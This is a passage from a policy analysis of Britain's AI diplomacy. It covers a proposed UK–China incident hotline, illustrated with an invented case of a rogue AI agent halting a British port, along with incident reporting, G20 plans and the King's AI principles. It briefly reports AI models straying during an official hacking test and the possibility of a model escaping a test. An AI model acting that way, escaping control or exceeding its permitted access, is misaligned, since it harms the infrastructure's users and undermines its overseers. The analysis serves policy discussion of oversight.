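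British ministers now have to decide whether Britain should disable the servers itself. That might stop the agent, but the same servers could also be running a Chinese hospital's booking system, and Chinese officials who saw them fail would have good reason to suspect a British attack.

Two calls would make sense. An NCSC specialist would give China's national computer emergency team the servers' addresses and ask it to disconnect the servers and keep their records. At the same time, an official who could speak for the prime minister would call a named office close to the Chinese leadership to explain what was happening and what Britain wanted. It would be just after ten in the morning in Beijing, but if the cranes had stopped at five in the afternoon in London, it would have been one in the morning there, so both offices need staff around the clock.

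Neither side would have to tell the other everything it knew.

| Caller | Could safely disclose | Would probably keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | When the cranes stopped, which servers the agent is using, and that Britain has not yet responded | How it traced the agent, and which other networks have the same weakness |
| China | Whether it can find the servers, when it will disconnect them, and whether its own agencies are involved | How it monitors its networks, and what hacking tools it has |

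A Chinese denial would be little evidence of innocence, because Beijing would deny involvement whether or not it was responsible. China's next actions would be more informative. Suppose ministers initially thought there was a 40% chance that the Chinese state was behind the attack. If a guilty government would disconnect the servers within an hour 30% of the time, and an innocent one 80% of the time, a disconnection within an hour should lower their estimate to 20%.

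The call's main use would be to give ministers a reason to wait an hour before retaliating, and to let China know that any British action was aimed at the agent. It would not restart the cranes, and a copy of the agent might already be running in another country. Ministers would also learn something if nobody answered, though silence could mean guilt, confusion or just that an official had no permission to speak.

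### Incident reporting does a different job

A hotline is for use during an incident. Europeans TODAY distinguishes it from testing, which can reveal a weakness before the public encounters it. Incident reporting, which Metreweli paired with hotlines, mostly happens after the incident, when officials and developers know enough to explain what went wrong.

| | Hotline | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
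| Timing | Minutes | Hours to weeks, depending on the rule |
| People involved | Officials who can speak for their leaders | Mostly technical agencies and developers |
| Content | What each side sees, intends and wants the other to do | Cause, harm, and how to prevent a repeat |
| Main danger it reduces | A mistaken response | The same accident happening elsewhere |

Nine days after its July hacking test began, AISI told OpenAI about the models that had strayed during it. That delay may be acceptable for a near miss that other laboratories should learn from, but a warning that late would be useless while a port was under attack.

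The best precedent comes from nuclear power. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of the 28th, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires a country to notify others at once if an accident may send significant radiation across a border. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and other details as they become available. Britain and China are both parties to the convention.

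AI incidents are harder to cover in a treaty than nuclear accidents, because instruments can measure radiation that crosses a border and a government usually knows where its reactors are. When an AI model escapes a test, the company that made it may be the only one to know. Britain has no law requiring developers to report such an event to the government, so a treaty with China might commit it to sharing information it has no right to collect. It would first need a domestic rule, perhaps one like New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

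Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour. But another Chinese rule would make foreign governments careful about what they report to China. Since 2021, companies that sell software or network equipment in China have had to tell the industry ministry about security flaws within 48 hours of learning of them. Western researchers suspect that some of this information reaches China's intelligence services. A British report that described an unpatched flaw could therefore help the next attacker. The two sides could reduce this danger by reporting the event immediately and the technical cause only after a patch was available, as people who find software flaws already do.

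### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was short and had no means of verification, but it was clearer than most promises about AI because it dealt with a single, identifiable decision.

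The talks resumed under Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views from a Stanford project, was less optimistic and described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

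On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a hotline for alerts about AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). It still needed Trump's approval the next day, according to *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026). Xi visited Washington that week, and both governments then announced that they would set up the hotline.

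The U.S. and Chinese announcements nearly matched. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text about "SI incidents" and a Chinese text about "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. If both sides mean the same technology, the difference is only in wording. But someone who reads "super intelligence" literally might think the agreement doesn't cover an ordinary AI agent shutting down a port.

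Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. At the talks before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. That would cover an attack on a power network, but each government would decide for itself whether a smaller event was serious enough to warrant an alert.

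In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Metreweli listed almost the same subjects in Doha 25 days later. Her proposal therefore looks more like a request for Britain to have what Washington was already negotiating than like a new approach to China.

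Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. This makes it closer to the nuclear accident convention than to the line Johnson used in 1967, although press reports compared it with a nuclear hotline. An alert can be a short notice from one technical office to another, and it doesn't ensure that anyone will discuss the two governments' next steps. A week after the speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

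#### "Major" decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

The next day Bessent described what Trump and Xi had agreed about military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes his interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by the technology, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

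The first promise would require a person to take part each time a drone picked a target, while the second would let a general order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. The leaders probably meant something closer to the second, since both countries are developing autonomous weapons and neither would give them up easily. Metreweli's phrase about humans remaining in control is just as open to interpretation, so governments could easily agree to it, but it would be hard to enforce.

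The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement, though in the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What China wants

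Beijing should have little difficulty accepting Metreweli's call for human control. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 used similar language and also called for testing, risk assessment and a larger say for developing countries.

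In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China has generally wanted the United Nations to have a central role and has objected to countries using export controls to hold others back. These positions serve its interests, since a broad organisation would give it more influence than a small group of American allies, and looser export controls would help its companies buy chips. Its concern about accidents may still be sincere, because a government that works so hard to control information at home has reason to fear software that nobody controls.

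The American position hinders the wider Chinese plan more than it hinders a hotline. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A hotline creates no institution and gives neither country power over the other's companies, so both governments can support it even if they disagree about almost everything else.

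The terms China accepted in September are the best public guide to how it might answer Metreweli. It agreed to a dialogue and a channel for incidents without requiring an end to chip controls. It would lose little by offering Britain something similar, but it is less clear that it would bother.

### Would a British line matter?

The United States and China develop nearly all of the most capable AI models, and Britain can't speak for the American companies. If an American model caused an accident in China, Chinese officials would want to talk to Washington. They might regard a British hotline as a courtesy, or as another way for the Americans to listen in.

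But the port in the invented case is British, so the British government would have to decide what to do. Passing messages through Washington would take longer and might entangle the incident in an American dispute with China over trade or Taiwan. Britain also has expertise to offer through AISI. If China cut its American line to punish Washington, a line to London could still carry messages, though it would not be a reliable backup because China could cut both.

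Relations between London and Beijing have been unsteady. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking each other's companies. In 2024 Britain accused hackers linked to the Chinese state of targeting members of parliament, and blamed another such group for breaking into the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections. China sent a vice-minister to the Bletchley summit in 2023, and annual talks between the finance ministries, which had stopped after 2019, resumed in January 2025. The head of Britain's armed forces visited Beijing that April, and Starmer went in January 2026, the first British prime minister to do so in eight years. These contacts took place when relations were fairly good, so they don't show that a hotline would work when relations were bad.

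Richard Moore, Metreweli's predecessor, had already combined warnings about China with support for contact. In 2021 he said Beijing believed its own propaganda about Western weakness and might miscalculate through overconfidence. In his farewell speech in September 2025, he said Britain wanted a respectful and constructive relationship, but that China had to follow the non-interference rules it publicly promotes. His warning about miscalculation is a good argument for a hotline, because a government that misjudges its opponents needs a way to hear from them directly.

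#### Spies, lies and silence

Espionage is a serious reason for caution. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Officials who discussed an incident with China could reveal which company was vulnerable or how British agencies had detected an intrusion. This risk is a strong argument against exchanging model weights, unpatched flaws or detailed test results, but a much weaker one against telling China that one of its servers is attacking a port, because the attacker already knows that.

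China could also use a hotline to lie. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter protested over the Moscow hotline, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, though Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader. The danger is greatest if a friendly answer leads officials to stop investigating. In the port case, Britain should keep defending its networks during the call and judge China by whether the servers go offline.

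The most likely failure is that nobody answers. No hotline design can force a government to answer, but Britain could ask for terms that make a reply more likely: a written first message that needs only an acknowledgement, an agreed list of events that justify a call, and a named office whose duty officer may reply without waiting for a political decision. It could also ask that both sides keep the line open during other disputes. China has cut military contacts before, so it might agree to this and still break its promise.

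A daily test would be the easiest way to find out how serious Beijing was. If the Chinese office stopped answering routine messages during a trade dispute, British officials would know before a crisis that they needed another way to reach Beijing.

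## Britain's plan for a global AI agreement in 2027

Besides a hotline, which helps only after something has gone wrong, Metreweli wanted governments to agree in advance on how companies should build AI. She said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a global agreement on "AI for Good". Britain can probably get most large economies to support a text, since they have signed several already, but one that changes what AI companies do will be much harder to get, because the G20 can't bind its members and President Trump opposes attempts to slow AI down.

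### What a G20 presidency can do

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no charter or permanent staff, and a different member takes the presidency each year. That country chooses the priorities, chairs the meetings, invites guests and writes the first drafts. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, then spend months negotiating the wording.

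The group works by consensus, so the chair can't overrule other members. The final declaration is not a treaty, and no court enforces it. Each government decides whether to turn the promises into law.

Such promises can still matter. When Britain chaired the G20 in 2009, leaders meeting in London set up the Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates banking standards that countries write into their own laws. In 2021, G20 leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on large companies. Britain and most of the European Union passed laws to apply it, but the United States did not, and other governments later agreed to exempt American companies from its main parts. Countries could easily apply an AI agreement just as unevenly.

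Members can also boycott a summit, as the United States did in South Africa in November 2025. The other leaders issued a declaration over its objections. Britain could also seek an AI agreement without the United States, but that would leave out most of the companies the agreement was meant to influence.

In Osaka in 2019, G20 leaders endorsed voluntary principles that call for AI to be human-centred, transparent and accountable. Britain therefore has to add something more specific, or it will spend a year getting governments to restate what they have already endorsed.

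### Four principles and a "Manchester Compact"

Burnham gave MPs four principles on 30 November. The first is control, meaning that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers should be transparent, telling governments and the public about risks and reporting incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. The fourth is that AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

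The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is more specific in places than Downing Street's summary. Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", as METR's team is at Anthropic. He also said developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors. Taken literally, that would rule out publishing the weights of any powerful model, since a developer can't choose who downloads them.

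Metreweli's phrase "AI for Good" covers only the last of these principles, which commits governments to the least. Her list for talks with China, which included testing and incident reporting, was closer to Burnham's full plan.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", named after the city where he will host the leaders' summit in November 2027. The compact is more likely to be a political declaration than a treaty, since the Prime Minister's Office speaks only of "agreeing" it. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) says leaders would "ratify" it at the summit, which suggests a treaty, but a summit can't ratify a treaty on behalf of national parliaments.

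AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the United States will hand the presidency to Britain. This will give other governments something technical to discuss from the start. Burnham has also offered them AISI's help with testing models. This may be Britain's best bargaining tool, because few countries have a comparable institute, and a right to test models is of little use to a government that can't test them. The November Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, including the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

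The timetable is slow by industry standards. OpenAI's last two flagship models came out about 75 days apart, and at that pace it could release four more before the Manchester summit. Burnham himself has said that waiting until November 2027 would be too slow, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which cites Politico. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, also expects that the timeline could shift. It would be quicker for AISI and its foreign counterparts to start using the testing standards early in 2027, and for the leaders to endorse them in November.

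### The King's ten principles

King Charles III can persuade rival executives to come to the same meeting, though he has no power to regulate AI. In September he invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then developed the Dumfries House Principles in confidential talks. It published them on 4 December, the day before Metreweli spoke, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the people who had worked on them.

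*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), published by the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists all ten principles. They describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and prudence at the frontier as common sense. AI must serve people and the environment, those with power over it should be accountable, and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". AI should also be safe, honest and transparent by design. Under the other principles, benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, work should be more fulfilling, access to education should be wider, and the principles should apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.

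ABC News paraphrased the accountability principle as a requirement that humans always be in control. Control and accountability are different, since a company can take responsibility for a decision that no person made. According to Thesis9, one of the principle's "practical implications" is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Because an appeal follows the decision, it can correct a wrongly refused benefit but cannot undo a missile strike.

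#### Who endorsed them?

Sources disagree on whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". But Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) supports Faisal. It says that people from those companies and Amazon took part in developing the principles, but doesn't say that any company signed them.

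Some participants endorsed the principles publicly. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed them and said developers must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about human values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

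The principles commit nobody to anything that a regulator could check. Ditchley says they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, and Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, describes them as values against which companies and governments can judge their choices. The Times nicknamed them the "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. Magna Carta at least had an enforcement clause, which let 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke his word. (The pope annulled it after ten weeks.)

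Their practical value depends on whether someone makes them more precise. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers would have to make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and keep testing and monitoring the system. An auditor could check whether a company had done those things, but not whether it had shown "prudence at the frontier".

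### Can a moral framework come before the law?

Metreweli wanted developers to adopt an "adaptive moral framework" without waiting for the law to catch up with AI, but she did not say what it would contain. The argument for such a framework is that serious harm could occur before any law takes effect, so developers need shared standards now and must update them as the technology changes.

The premise about delay has some support. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for products that the first draft had barely covered.

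But laws can move faster than that, depending partly on how urgently politicians want them. California's law on frontier models took effect less than a year after it was introduced, though the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Britain's Parliament passed emergency powers for the coronavirus pandemic in under a week.

#### The record of voluntary promises

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. The frameworks were to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

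Most of the large American companies published something by the deadline, though Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, also made the promise but missed the deadline. The Next Web reported that it also published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in 2026. The promise therefore changed what many companies did but had little visible effect on Zhipu, one of the most important open-weight developers.

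Even companies with frameworks have disputed what they promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, but the company said it was keeping them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Apollo and OpenAI's argument over access is similar.

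In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about an earlier set of promises. The average score was just over 50%. A company with a low score may have been doing what it promised without describing it publicly, but outsiders can't tell, which is a weakness of promises that nobody inspects.

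Voluntary promises are also less reliable when several companies have to keep them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise not to release a dangerous model. The chance that all five keep it is 59%. If legal penalties raised each company's chance to 99%, the combined chance would be 95%. The real difference might be larger, because a company that sees a rival break its promise has more reason to break its own.

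#### The case for law

A law can give inspectors the right to enter, punish companies that lie, and apply to companies that did not come to the palace. It also protects careful developers from losing customers to careless ones. Some developers seem to want this. Burnham told MPs he had heard from people in the industry, including at Anthropic, that "intervention is needed".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the King's principles but said companies can't go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. He pointed to recent cyberattacks and the threat to encryption. He also criticized governments for offering AI companies incentives while the companies warn about their own products.

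Legislation also has drawbacks. A rule written for today's models may not cover the dangers of next year's, and a British law would not bind a developer in Beijing that did no business in Britain.

The best argument for Metreweli's view is that voluntary promises can become the basis for a law. AI developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and California then required large developers to publish one and follow it. The state could move quickly partly because companies had already shown that the work was possible. A moral framework can help in this way if governments mean to replace it with a law, but they can also use it as an excuse for never passing one.

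Britain is an example of that risk. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government still puts international agreement ahead of dedicated legislation at home, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

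A reasonable argument for this order is that a strict British law might lead developers to release their models elsewhere first. But Britain would not need anyone else's consent to pass a short law that gave AISI a right to test models sold in Britain and made developers report serious incidents. Such a law would also help the negotiations, because Burnham would be asking other governments to do what Britain had already done.

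### What earlier summits produced

Since 2023, governments have held a series of summits on AI. The record of these summits suggests that many countries will sign a general text, but that some important ones will decline when the text becomes specific or touches on a national dispute.

| Summit | Main results | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on AI risks by 28 countries and the European Union; a separate plan for governments to test models | China signed the declaration but was not part of the testing plan |
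| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety promises from 16 companies; a ministerial statement on severe risks | China did not sign the ministerial statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, signed by about 60 countries | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A broad declaration and several voluntary projects, with more than 80 countries signing | None of the leading AI powers |

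The institutions created at the Bletchley summit have had more effect than its declaration, which got the most attention. Britain launched what is now AISI, and Burnham credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with creating it. The United States announced its own institute, the forerunner of CAISI, as CryptoSlate reported in *King Charles decrees ‘rapidly advancing AI’ needs to be ‘safe and secure’*. Governments also commissioned a shared scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

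Britain's refusal to sign the 2025 Paris statement is an awkward precedent for Burnham. Britain said the text was not clear enough about how global governance would work and did not deal properly with national security. Those criticisms were fair, but other countries may now make them of the Manchester compact. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI.

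The United States, China and Britain all signed the New Delhi declaration, but it was voluntary and contained few concrete commitments. If Burnham measures success by the number of signatures, he will be tempted to produce a similar one.

A binding treaty is possible among fewer countries. Britain, the United States and the European Union signed a Council of Europe convention on AI in September 2024. It creates legal duties for countries that ratify it but lets them exempt activities that protect national security. That exemption would cover much of what worries Metreweli.

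### Washington's answer

CIA director John Ratcliffe responded to Metreweli's speech the same day at a defence conference in California. He emphasised what AI could do for disease research and for food and water security, according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* He said AI was "like any technology" and that people just had to make sure it was "properly directed for the right things".

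Ratcliffe's remarks fit well with "AI for Good" but are harder to reconcile with Metreweli's warning about control. If AI is like any other technology, the danger lies in who uses it, and governments mainly have to keep it from their enemies. Metreweli and Burnham also fear that AI may improve itself until nobody can direct it, which no earlier technology could do.

President Trump has been blunter. On 19 September he accused liberals of wanting the "destruction" of AI, said he would not let it happen and announced a government "AI Force", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Will Not Tolerate Attempts to Slow AI Growth* (2026). He then told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Burnham told the assembly a few hours later that Britain could be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", as Hits Radio's *Burnham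 says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported.

Burnham argued that Britain suited that role because it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the European Union and works with China, India and Brazil. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that Britain has an independent voice because it does not lead the AI race. But China has reason to doubt that America's closest ally would be neutral. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead the effort but needs the support of both the United States and China.

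An agreement is still possible. None of Burnham's four principles limits the speed of AI development, and he was careful to describe them as "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase". Trump has accepted a voluntary safety accord with American companies and an incident channel with China, so the two largest AI powers have already accepted weak versions of some of what Burnham wants.

| Burnham's principle | What could win support | What will probably cause a dispute |
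|---|---|---|
| Human control | A general promise, like the one Trump and Xi made on military decisions | Limits on using AI to build its successor |
| Transparency | Alerts between governments about serious incidents | A duty on companies to disclose what they know |
| Independent checks | Shared testing methods | Outside experts with a right to enter American or Chinese laboratories |
| AI for good | Joint work on medicine and science | Restrictions on publishing powerful open-weight models |

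An agreement made up of the items in the middle column would be worth having, especially if it included common testing methods and a deadline for reporting incidents. It would do much less about AI that builds itself, the danger Burnham stressed most, because addressing that danger requires some limit on what companies do in private.

If the G20 can't agree, Burnham could start with the countries that can. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a report by Politico, calls his plan a "coalition of the willing". It describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and the tight timetable as a diplomatic minefield. Such a coalition could require independent testing of any hosted model sold to businesses in its member countries. If it included the European Union, Japan and India, few American developers would want to give up that many customers. The coalition would have much less influence over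 a model that anyone can download free from a company outside it.
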